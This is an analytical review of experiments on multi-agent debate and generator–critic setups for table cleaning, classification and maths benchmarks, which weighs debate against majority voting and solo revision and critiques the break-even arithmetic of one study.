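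A better test uses measured quantities. The condition implies that debate should do more harm where the generator is already accurate. Across 100 workflow tasks, the generator's score without a critic had a correlation of −0.25 with the change due to debate (p = 0.013). The correlation is in the predicted direction, but the score without a critic explains only about 6% of the variation in that change.

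### The short version of the rule

Parmar and colleagues also give a simpler condition, that debate helps if the critic is more accurate than the generator. This is correct only if repair is certain. On a yes/no task where the generator obeys every verdict, the final answer is always the critic's, so accuracy after critique equals the critic's accuracy. If the chance of repair is 0.2 and baseline accuracy is 80%, the critic would have to be right more than 95% of the time for debate to help.

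They use the short version to explain why a model that checked its own workflow plans by running code gained nothing. They argue that a model is about as accurate at criticising its own output as at generating it, so repair and damage cancel out. But they put the chance of repairing such a plan at 0.2, and the baseline was 81%. With those figures, equal accuracy implies a loss of about 12 points if the generator acts on every objection. The measured loss was 1.3 points and not significant.

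Their two tests of the short version rely on indirect measures of the critic's accuracy. For finding faulty cells, they used the precision of the labels after the debate, which is a result of the debate they were trying to predict. For workflow plans, they used the share of steps added during debate that addressed real problems in the data (48.1%), which does not measure how often the critic accepted steps that were already right.

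### Dependent outputs and the outside comparisons

For outputs that depend on one another, such as the steps of a workflow, Parmar and colleagues multiply the whole balance by (1 − ρβ). Here ρ runs from 0 for independent items to 1 for fully dependent ones, and β is the number of further items that one bad objection spoils, which they estimate at about 1.3 for workflows. This factor shrinks predicted losses, although they say it explains why bad objections do disproportionate harm to workflows. At ρ = 0.5, it turns a predicted loss of 10 points into one of 3.5, and when ρ exceeds about 0.77 it turns a loss into a gain. Their appendix does not resolve the problem, since it repeats the formula and assumes that corrections do not cascade. Multiplying only the damage term by (1 + ρβ) would match their description.

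The 19 outside comparisons come from eight papers on tasks from arithmetic to translation. Parmar and colleagues rated the critic's accuracy and the chance of repair for each comparison after the results were public, so knowing the outcome could have influenced the ratings. They print ten of the 19 and refer readers to an appendix for the rest, but no appendix contains them. They count the two "mixed" outcomes among the ten as matching a prediction of "hurts/neutral". The printed table also leaves out the generator's baseline, which is needed to apply the condition.

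"Zero false positives" also misdescribes their findings. They acknowledge that debate had no effect on some tasks where the condition predicted a benefit, and those are false positives in the ordinary sense. Their evidence instead supports the claim that debate did not significantly improve any task where they had predicted harm or no effect.

Some of the ratings conflict with measurements from other work. Parmar and colleagues put the chance of repair on GSM8K at about 1, although an answer there can be any number and Hegde measured 12.3% with Llama-2-7B. Peer debate can do better than a retry because a model may read the right answer in another model's reply, but that depends on what the other models know. Parmar and colleagues also count debate's eight-point gain on GSM8K as a success, but that gain is over a single answer. When Huang and colleagues reran the debate, a majority vote over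 the same number of answers scored higher.

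## The same critic on different tasks: an experiment in data cleaning

Experiments on critique usually differ in models and procedure as well as in task, which makes it hard to tell what the task contributes. Parmar and colleagues changed mainly the task. They ran their generator and adversarial critic with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1, and compared the outcome with a single answer from the same model. The tasks came from three public benchmarks:

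| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks used | Median table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaTElDa | list every faulty cell in a table | 100 | 62 rows, 9 columns |
| AutoDCWorkflow | plan the steps for cleaning a table | 50–100 | 15 rows, 8 columns |
| MMTU | answer questions about tables | 200 | 26 rows, 6 columns |

*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,136 questions of 25 kinds. Parmar and colleagues used 50 questions of each of four kinds: finding errors, filling in missing values, matching records and matching columns.

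### Finding faulty cells

Most cells in a table are correct, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds the faulty ones. Ahmadi, Paulußen and Abedjan (2025), in *Demonstrating Matelda for Multi-Table Error Detection*, list three collections of 96 tables in which between 2% and 9% of the cells are faulty. A model that flagged nothing in those tables would still be right about at least 91% of the cells. Researchers therefore use a score called F1:

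F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged cells that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty cells that the model flags. Suppose a table has 20 faulty cells and a model flags 10 cells, of which 5 are faulty. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its F1 is 0.33.

Claude 4 Sonnet did badly alone. It missed about five in six faulty cells, and most of the cells it flagged were fine. With the critic, its F1 rose from 0.191 to 0.465:

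| Procedure | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.191 | 0.279 | 0.172 | 4,539 |
| Majority vote, three samples | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.149 | 7,485 |
| Majority vote, five samples | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.158 | 12,519 |
| Generator and critic | 0.465 | 0.685 | 0.441 | 28,558 |

The F1 scores are averages over tables, so they differ from the F1 computed from average precision and recall. The critic raised the score on 80 of the 100 tables and lowered it on 11. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 22 to 33 points, which makes this the best-supported result in the study.

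Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain to pruning, in which the critic challenges a false flag and the generator withdraws it because it cannot defend it. This can explain the rise in precision but not the rise in recall, because withdrawing flags does not identify more faulty cells. The critic's standard instructions also tell it to look for problems that the generator missed, so much of the gain probably came from new flags. If so, the critic did more than their theory describes, since the theory treats detection as reversing wrong yes/no labels.

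The generator and critic used more than twice as many tokens as the five-sample vote, so this is not the equal-compute comparison that overturned the early debate results. But adding samples to the vote would probably not have closed the gap, because the score fell slightly between three and five samples, and the samples tended to miss the same cells. On 62 of the 100 tables, the vote scored below the average of its samples, because a majority rule discards a correct flag that only one or two samples raised. For a model that misses most errors, a stronger baseline would keep every cell that any sample flagged and then check those cells.

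The other three models also gained, but by very different amounts:

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with critic | Tables better | Tables worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 80 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 57 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 39 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 39 | 19 |

Gemini's gain is partly an artefact of formatting. When it worked alone, 87% of its answers scored zero, largely because the scoring program could not parse them. With a critic, the share fell to 42%. The extra calls gave Gemini more chances to produce a readable list, and clearer formatting instructions might have done the same with far fewer calls.

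The critic helped Claude less on large tables. On 15 tables of 10,000 rows, which the models read in blocks of 500, it added 10 points instead of 27 (p = 0.011). Qwen and DeepSeek scored close to zero on these tables with or without a critic.

Some of the errors may have been impossible for any critic to detect, because Parmar and colleagues showed their models one table at a time. The benchmark is named after a system in *MaTElDa* (Ahmadi, Speckmann and colleagues, 2025) that was designed to search many tables together. In the demonstration paper, a chess table contains the entry "Rated Classic game", and only another table from the same website makes it clear that the entry should read "Rated Classical game".

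### Planning a cleaning workflow

The workflow benchmark gives the model a table and a purpose for cleaning it. In one example from *AutoDCWorkflow* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the purpose is to find the main types of facility that inspectors visited at the highest risk level. Before cleaning, the answer is "SCHOOOL, RESTUARANT, school, GROCRY STORE". To turn this into three correct names, the model has to choose steps such as removing stray spaces, changing everything to capitals and merging variant spellings.

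Many plans can do this equally well. Li and colleagues call their human-written workflows a "silver" standard because different curators would clean the same table differently. In a case study, two small models chose different steps, and each used fewer than the human curator, but both cleaned the table well enough to get the right answer. A critic can therefore object to almost any plan, even a correct one.

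All four models scored lower with the critic, by 1.6 to 15.5 points, but few of the losses are statistically significant. Gemini lost 12.9 points, but on only 20 tasks, and its output on several of them was partial or empty. Claude lost the least, falling from 0.871 to 0.855 on 50 tasks, which could easily be chance (p = 0.70). Two of its runs with what appears to be the same set-up scored 0.855 and 0.825, so chance variation between runs can exceed this loss. On a larger set of 84 tasks, the loss was 7.0 points and significant, which is better evidence that the critic did some harm.

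How much harm the critic did depends on the measure. Parmar and colleagues lead with a score they call factual consistency, which is not one of the benchmark's three measures. Those are whether the cleaned table gives the right answer, how closely its values match a clean copy, and how much the steps overlap with the human workflow. The paper also reports cell accuracy, which is close to the benchmark's comparison with a clean copy. It hardly changed when the critic was added (0.894 without, 0.899 with). When both models were given the whole table, cell accuracy with the critic was 0.946.

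The two scores diverge because the critic led the generator to propose steps for columns that did not exist. The program that runs the workflows skips steps it cannot carry out, so these steps lower the plan's score but do not change the data. The program recognises only about 20 common operations, so it may also have skipped some sound steps.

The critic also had an effect that the averages don't show. The number of perfect plans out of 50 rose from 22 to 28, but the average score of the remaining plans fell from about 0.77 to 0.67. Parmar and colleagues recommend using a program to check the structure of each plan. Checking for columns that don't exist, for example, could catch some of the bad plans and keep the good ones.

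Changes to what the critic reads also had uncertain effects. Hiding the models' roles raised factual consistency by 2.2 points (p = 0.39) and lowered cell accuracy by 1.8 points (p = 0.54), so the advice to "always anonymize" is based on a difference that may be noise. Giving the generator and the critic different halves of the table led to a 6.0-point drop (p = 0.084). The critic saw different problems in its half, so it rejected steps that the generator's half justified.

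### Answer space or checkability

So far the results fit the idea that critics help with labels and harm generated text. Parmar and colleagues then tested that idea on four tasks built from the same MaTElDa tables. Two are kinds of detection and generation with a single output: locating one error, and writing one item of a profile, a description of what a table contains. The others ask for several outputs: new values for all the faulty cells, and a profile with several items. The rows below run from the lowest first-answer score to the highest:

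| Task | Claude alone | Claude with critic | Qwen alone | Qwen with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair all faulty cells (F1) | 0.206 | 0.467 | 0.136 | 0.238 |
| Profile, several items (F1) | 0.537 | 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.457 |
| Locate one error (accuracy) | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.642 |
| Profile, one item (accuracy) | 0.920 | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.720 |

With the critic, Claude gained 26 points on repairing errors and did better on 76 of 100 tables, even though repair is a generative task in which the new value could be any text. It gained nothing on locating errors, which is a detection task. Parmar and colleagues concluded that the answer space does not determine whether a critic helps. In their revised account, a critic helps when it can check each item separately against the source data.

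The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the critic helps where the first answer is poor. For Qwen, the higher the first-answer score, the worse the critic's effect. The same order holds for Claude, except for two middle rows that barely changed. Because the models did worst on the easily checked task, these four experiments cannot separate the effect of checkability from that of baseline accuracy. The MMTU questions give some evidence that baseline accuracy is not the full explanation. Claude matched 98% of records correctly alone and 100% with the critic, even though the critic had many correct answers it could have spoiled, but the difference is only one question in 50.

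Locating one error is also a strange example of a constrained task. The median table has about 560 cells, so a generator told that its choice is wrong still has hundreds of others to pick from. Parmar and colleagues assume that repair is certain in this task, as it is for a yes/no label. If finding the right cell after an objection is hard, the flat result is unsurprising.

Repair may be a weak test for a different reason. Claude's F1 for proposing correct values was almost the same as its F1 for finding the faulty cells, both alone (0.206 and 0.191) and with the critic (0.467 and 0.465), so supplying the value seems to have added no difficulty. Either most errors had an obvious replacement or the scoring was lenient about values, so the task may have been little more than detection.

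Finding and fixing come apart when the replacement is not obvious. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, had newer models clean a table of US hospitals in which the letter x had replaced some characters, and then a copy with invented names in place of the real ones. The table shows F1 for the columns that name or locate a hospital:

| Model | Real names: found | Real names: repaired | Invented names: found | Invented names: repaired |
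|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

These models could often detect that an invented name was damaged without being able to restore it. A critic that pointed to the damaged cell would therefore have given them little new information.

The task was not easy when there were only a few possible answers either. In a table of films, some release years appeared as a range of three consecutive years, and the middle one was right 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91% of these right for real films, but only 18% after Yang and colleagues replaced the titles and other names with invented ones built from English words, even though the ranges stayed the same. When it didn't recognise the film, the model mostly chose the first year.

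Yang and colleagues sort errors by the evidence that remains in the table for correcting them. A percentage sign stuck to a number can be removed using the cell alone. A misspelt name may have a matching candidate elsewhere in the table, while a missing film identifier may not appear there at all. This distinction is finer than the one between labelling and generating, and it is more useful for judging what a critic with only the table could contribute.

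Parmar and colleagues scored checkability with three yes/no questions: whether the task asks for several separate outputs, whether a reader can verify each one by looking up cells in the source table, and whether the range of valid answers is small. If at least two answers are yes, the score predicts that the critic will help or at least do no harm. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect on all nine tasks where the critic had one. A developer can answer the questions before running anything, which is an advantage over a rule that needs the critic's accuracy.

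The answers involve judgement, however. Parmar and colleagues treat a new value for a faulty cell as something a critic can look up, but a value for an empty cell as something that needs interpretation. This distinction is partly justified, because a misspelt city name contains most of the right answer and an empty cell contains none of it. But a faulty cell may also hold a plausible wrong number with no clue to the right one, and then correcting it is the same task as filling an empty cell.

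### Six versions of the critic

An objection to all of this is that the adversarial critic was just badly instructed. Parmar and colleagues tried six sets of instructions on four tasks. The figures show the change in points from the single model's score:

| Critic's instructions | Cleaning workflow | Missing values | Faulty cells (MaTElDa) | Faulty cells (MMTU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single model's score* | *79.9* | *78.5* | *30.1* | *76.0* |
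| Find errors, challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Same, without hostile wording | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
| Verify the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Act as a collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Work through a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

No version of the critic improved every task. The checklist version did best on workflows and worst on missing values, where it rejected 66.3% of valid proposals. One of its checks asked whether a proposed value already existed in the table. That rule works well for another task, but the right value for an empty cell often isn't in the table yet.

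Detection improved even without a hostile critic. Every version helped on MaTElDa, and the collaborator scored highest. Its lead is uncertain, though, because its score comes from 20 tables, as do the scores for the minimal version and the one without hostile wording. Among the three versions that ran on 100 tables, the adversarial critic scored 6 points higher than the other two. So a hostile tone may add something, but most of the benefit comes from a second look at the table.

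The sweep also weakens some of the main results. The single model scored 0.301 on MaTElDa here and 0.191 in the main experiment, while the adversarial critic's score was about the same (0.486 and 0.465). The gain therefore shrank from 27 points to 18.5, mainly because the baseline was higher. On missing values, the critic in the main experiment lowered the score by 12 points on 50 questions, spoiling seven right answers and correcting one. On 200 questions, the adversarial critic lowered the score by only two points. The MMTU column doesn't support the claim that critics consistently help detection, since two versions lowered the score and one left it unchanged.

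Parmar and colleagues attribute the losses on generative tasks to *critique-induced confusion*, in which the critic invents a problem and the generator accepts it and makes a sound answer worse. They read the transcripts of 50 workflow tasks and found that the generator agreed with 95.3% of the adversarial critic's points. The average plan grew from 10.3 steps to 13.3, and only about half of the added steps addressed a real problem in the data.

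They describe the generator as withdrawing correct steps and replacing them with invented ones, but their figures support only the second claim. The share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 46% to 35%, while the share of dirty columns that the plan covered stayed at about 79% in every version with a critic. If the generator had been dropping many good steps, coverage should have fallen. The damage came mostly from unnecessary additions, which suggests that a developer could limit it by capping or filtering new steps, without protecting the old ones.

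The critic did more harm where the plan was already good. It lowered scores by 6.3 points on tasks where the single model scored at least 0.95, and raised them by 3.2 points on tasks where the single model scored below 0.60. This is consistent with the break-even arithmetic, but some of the pattern would appear even if the critic did nothing. Some of the high first scores come from lucky runs, so a second run on those tasks will tend to score lower, and for the same reason a second run on the low-scoring tasks will tend to score higher. Scoring each task with several single-model runs before sorting them would separate this effect from the critic's.

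Instructing the generator to act only on objections that cited specific data limited the additions. It accepted 60.3% of the critic's points instead of 95.3%, and its average plan had 9.4 steps, slightly fewer than without any critic. With the fact-verifying critic, this generator scored 2.7 points above the single model, but no text-only critic gave a significant gain on those 50 tasks with any generator.

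### A critic that runs code

The last experiment gave the critic a way to check its objections. It could write short Python programs that queried the table and read the output before returning a verdict. If it suspected, say, that a date column mixed two formats, it could count the entries in each. Parmar and colleagues compared this with a critic that could only read, and with a single model that used the same tool to check its own plan:

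| Set-up | Claude 4 Sonnet | Change | Qwen3 235B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.814 | – | 0.907 | – |
| Single model, runs code | 0.801 | −1.3 | – | – |
| Text-only critic | 0.743 | −7.0 | 0.793 | −11.4 |
| Critic runs code | 0.817 | +0.3 | 0.930 | +2.4 |
| Critic runs code, generator acts only on cited evidence | 0.867 | +5.3 | – | – |

Claude's scores come from 84 tasks (78 for the single model with code), and Qwen's from 47. The 7.0-point loss and the 5.3-point gain are significant at the 5% level. Running code removed the harm done by the text-only critic, and adding the evidence rule produced a gain. That combination was the only set-up in which a critic significantly improved the workflow plans.

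Parmar and colleagues present the experiment as a two-by-two design that varies whether there is a separate critic and whether code is available, and say it proves that a separate adversary is essential. But the condition that gained 5.3 points also had the evidence rule, while the other three let the model use any feedback. The fair comparison with those three is the code-running critic without the rule, which gained 0.3 points. On that comparison, access to code made the critic harmless, but adding the critic brought no benefit over a single answer.

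We can't credit the critic with the 5.3 points without a comparison to a single model with code that followed the same evidence rule. Two other results, both obtained without a critic, make it plausible that such a model would improve. Yang and colleagues changed the directors of well-known films in a table and told the models to trust the table. Under an ordinary prompt, the four commercial models changed 68–100% of these entries back to the real directors. When explicitly told to rely on the evidence in the table, they changed at most 40%, and some changed none.

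The other result comes from the workflow benchmark. Li and colleagues had one model choose a step, run it, inspect the quality of the changed column and continue until nothing was left to fix. With Google's Gemma 2-27B, the F1 of the final answers was 0.63, against 0.30 when the same model wrote the whole plan at once. Gemma is much weaker than Claude 4 Sonnet, and the loop also divided the work into smaller prompts, so checking does not account for all of the gain. Still, a single model can benefit from seeing the results of its own steps on these tasks.

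The figures for Qwen also complicate the compliance explanation. Without special instruction, Qwen accepted only about 60% of the criticisms it received, while Claude accepted nearly all of them. If the harm came mainly from following bad advice, Qwen should have lost less with the text-only critic, unless it rejected the wrong criticisms. It lost 11.4 points, compared with 7.0 for Claude, although Qwen's loss is not significant.

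### What newer models would change

The models in these experiments are older than those in use in December 2026. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B already trailed the leaders in August 2025, when they scored 57.9% and 52.9% on the full MMTU benchmark in tests by Xing and colleagues, against 69.6% for GPT-5. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested on the hospital table are more recent, and they found nearly all the damaged names and addresses on the first attempt. Their F1 was between 0.95 and 1.00, so a critic could have added at most five points, compared with the 27 points that Claude 4 Sonnet gained on MaTElDa.

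Newer models still do poorly on some data cleaning. On the table of films, the same four models found errors in the identifying columns with an F1 of 0.17 to 0.56, and repaired them with an F1 of 0.11 to 0.36. Many of those errors are legitimate entries from another film website, such as a list of writers with one more name than the reference has. A critic reading the same table can't tell which website the benchmark uses as its reference, so any objection to these entries would be a guess.

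An answer key can also count a good correction as an error. Yang and colleagues found that the reference copy of Rayyan, a benchmark table of medical articles, contains values that a spreadsheet program had converted by mistake. Of the 461 repairs for which one model-written cleaning program received credit, 434 reproduced the reference's altered dates. A correction to a journal's serial number received no credit, although it agreed with the PubMed database. On a table like this, a critic with access to outside records could improve the data but lower the score.

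## Classification, multiple choice and exact-answer problems

On questions with a single right answer, debate rarely beats a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls, and in several experiments it does worse. Many published gains come from comparing debate with a single answer, which takes far less computation to produce. Parmar and colleagues' critic, however, found faulty table cells far more reliably than a majority vote did.

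### What debate has to beat

Researchers compare debate with a single answer from the same model, with solo revision (the model reconsiders its answer without seeing any others), or with a majority vote. A vote that uses as many calls as the debate is usually the hardest to beat, because extra answers help even if the models never read one another's work. Suppose a model gets 60% of yes/no questions right and makes its errors independently on each attempt. A vote over three answers would be right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine 73%. A debate that uses nine calls and reaches 70% is ten points better than one answer but three points worse than the nine-answer vote. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this, and it did not help at all with finding faulty cells.

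Zhang and colleagues ran their five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy (%) of GPT-4o-mini on six of them, with the method of Du and colleagues in the last column:

| Benchmark | One direct answer | One step-by-step answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
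| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| GSM8K (exact answer) | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| MATH (exact answer) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

Debate beat the direct answer in every row, which is the only comparison many earlier papers made. It beat a single step-by-step answer in mathematics but never on multiple choice, and on MATH it also beat the vote. Zhang and colleagues write that this method fell short of step-by-step reasoning on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but their table contradicts that for mathematics. No debate method significantly beat step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The prompts may explain part of the shortfall, because the method of Du and colleagues did not instruct debaters to reason step by step. Adding that instruction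 consistently improved debate.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of answers exactly. They tested 23 open-weight models, most of them small, on 100 questions per task. Debate followed the method of Du and colleagues, with three copies of a model giving nine answers in all, and the vote took nine independent answers from the same model. Average accuracy (%) was:

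| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. Voting gained just as much on GSM8K and MMLU and did significantly better than debate on CommonSenseQA. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens.

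In these runs, debate corrected more answers than it damaged, as agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. A critic or debate that meets the break-even condition improves on the first answer, but it may do no better than a vote that uses the same number of calls, and can do worse. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat for three more rounds.

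Ferreira and colleagues found that giving debaters different personalities and reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA by 2.1 to 4.4 points compared with plain debate. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the harm came from playing a role at all, and variety reduced it slightly. The more capable models lost less accuracy, so the penalty may not apply to the strongest current models.

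*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also gave both methods the same budget. It reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

### Debate against solo revision

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with solo revision. In its main experiment, ten copies of a small model answered a question, read the other nine answers in each of two further rounds, and then voted. In the control, the ten copies also revised twice and voted, but each saw only its own earlier answer. The control is therefore a vote among ten self-critics, with as many calls as the debate but between a half and a third of the tokens. In another condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of difficult science, logic, economics and accounting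 questions with four options. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solo revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
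| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Solo revision beat debate in all six rows, although neither difference for Llama is significant. In five rows, reasoning about unrelated problems also did better than reasoning about the question itself, so the content of the other agents' arguments contributed little or nothing.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the most extreme. A vote over the first answers of its ten copies was right 27.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 18.3% after one exchange. Solo revision solved the problem in 100 attempts where debate did not. In 56 of those, most of the copies had the right answer before they read one another's.

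Much of the gain from revision on GSM-Hard probably came from giving the model more room to calculate. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning. When a single copy of Qwen got a larger output limit and an instruction to check its work, it scored 43.5% instead of 25.6%. With the same change on MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, compared with 60.7% for debate, which used 17,401.

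Some of debate's losses to solo revision are less robust than others. Qwen's six-point loss on MMLU-Hard disappeared with more random sampling, when it scored 61.7% with debate and 60.0% with solo revision. Ministral's debate score on MMLU-Hard was only 40.7% in an early run that limited each reply to 350 tokens. By the last round, 82% of its replies broke off before stating an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 62.0%.

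Ferreira and colleagues found a similar fault in their own runs. For five models, the growing transcript reached the server's limit on text length, and the agents returned empty answers. Debate at first trailed the vote by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to less than a tenth of a point when they reran the affected tests with a higher limit. Some of the evidence against debate may therefore reflect truncated text, and a developer who runs long debates could lose accuracy the same way without noticing.

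*The Cost of Consensus* also found that, for 81.0% of the MMLU-Hard questions, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer at the end of the debate, but the team chose it for only 62.0%. The paper treats the difference as a measure of how much correct knowledge the team discards. This measure is weak for four-option questions, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random would be right 94% of the time.

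On MMLU-Hard, debate's largest lead over solo revision came with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. Debate scored 90%, solo revision 87%, a vote over the ten first answers 86% and a single answer 85%. The test had 100 questions, so debate got three more right than solo revision. Debate used about 15 times as many tokens as a single answer.

### Good first votes that discussion spoils

Wynn and colleagues took a vote over three agents' first answers and another after two rounds of debate. The first vote needs three calls and the second nine, so this baseline is cheaper than the debate. Any loss means that the extra calls made the answers worse. They tried ten teams of three, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in different proportions:

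| Benchmark | Teams that did worse after debate | Teams that did better | Range of change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 10 | 0 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| MMLU | 7 | 3 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 6 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Three of the ten losses on CommonSenseQA are 1.2 points or less, which is within the noise, but no team gained.

Zhang and colleagues print an exchange that shows how discussion can overturn a majority vote on this kind of question. Asked what one feels when having fun, two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, the first two switched to "laughter" and the third to "pleasure", which reversed the majority. Each agent found a reason to accept the other option because both words go with having fun. Huang and colleagues had suggested that CommonSenseQA has the same weakness.

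### Mixed-model teams

Different models make different mistakes, so debate between them can correct more errors than debate between copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having each agent use either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random for every reply. With Du and colleagues' method, mixed teams averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama debating itself. The 6.4% improvement they report is relative to the average of the two same-model scores.

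That average includes the weaker model. In the paper's tables, one step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0% over the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where the paper also tests voting, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers averages 80.4% and the mixed debate 80.0%. The mixed debate was better than the other debates, but GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, did as well without any debate.

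Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared a three-round debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The 1.04-point difference is small but statistically reliable, and it was similar (0.93 points) on a second set of questions.

When different models debated, they overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities in their first answers, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. On knowledge questions, weak and middling teams sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more, but in those cases voting gained 16.4 points and debate 13.5. Most of the benefit came from having different models, and voting was enough to get it. Debate significantly beat voting in only one arrangement, by 2.8 points on MMLU, where a five-agent team included the weakest of its four models twice.

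A weak member can also lower a team's accuracy. Wynn and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy by seven to eight points on all three benchmarks in teams with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and one of the weaker Mistral 7B. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that a team with five copies each of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for a Qwen-only debate. However, a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard, although Llama scored 39.3% and Ministral 20.7% when each debated only copies of itself. On MMLU-Hard the same team scored 48.0%, less than Ministral's 62.0%. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions, so the Llama and Ministral team's gain on GSM-Hard needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

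### Tasks where debate or critique helped

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest gains on a classification task. Two small models each read a short story set in one of 75 countries and judge whether a character's behaviour fits the local etiquette, answering yes, no or neither. Each then comments on the other's answer and answers again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and chooses the final answer. The researchers tested all 21 pairings of seven models.

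The final decision was more accurate than either model's single answer in 20 of the 21 pairings. On average it was right 76.3% of the time, compared with about 67% for one small model alone. But the larger model used as the judge was right 79.2% of the time when it answered directly in a single call, and only two pairings matched that. A developer who already has the judge would usually do better to ask it the question directly. The small models still benefited from the exchange, as the accuracy of their own decisions rose to about 72% before the judge took part. The main comparisons are with single answers and solo revision, so it is unclear whether a vote over several small models would have done as well.

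In the same study, a relevant fact improved accuracy much more than discussion did. When the prompt included the local norm that applied to the story, the small models' average accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. Solo revision then added about two points, and an exchange with another model added about five.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions with two possible answers or factual questions with free-form answers. Some of the agents first read a passage that supported a wrong answer. The researchers compared the debate with a vote over three independent answers, with the same number of samples having read the passage. The vote takes less compute than the debate, which runs for at least three turns.

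When no agent had read a false passage, debate and voting did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better. On questions of moral judgement, debate that ended in a vote scored 7 to 12 points lower than voting alone, because the misled agent persuaded others who would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate helped only when two or three agents were misled, by up to 24 points for two of the three models tested. When all three had read the false passage, no agent had better information to share, so the gain must have come from the models reconsidering the passage, which solo revision might also achieve. Under voting, a one-sentence warning that the passage could be unreliable recovered up to 18 points with almost no extra computation.

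These tests used only passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading, so the figures describe unusually effective misinformation.

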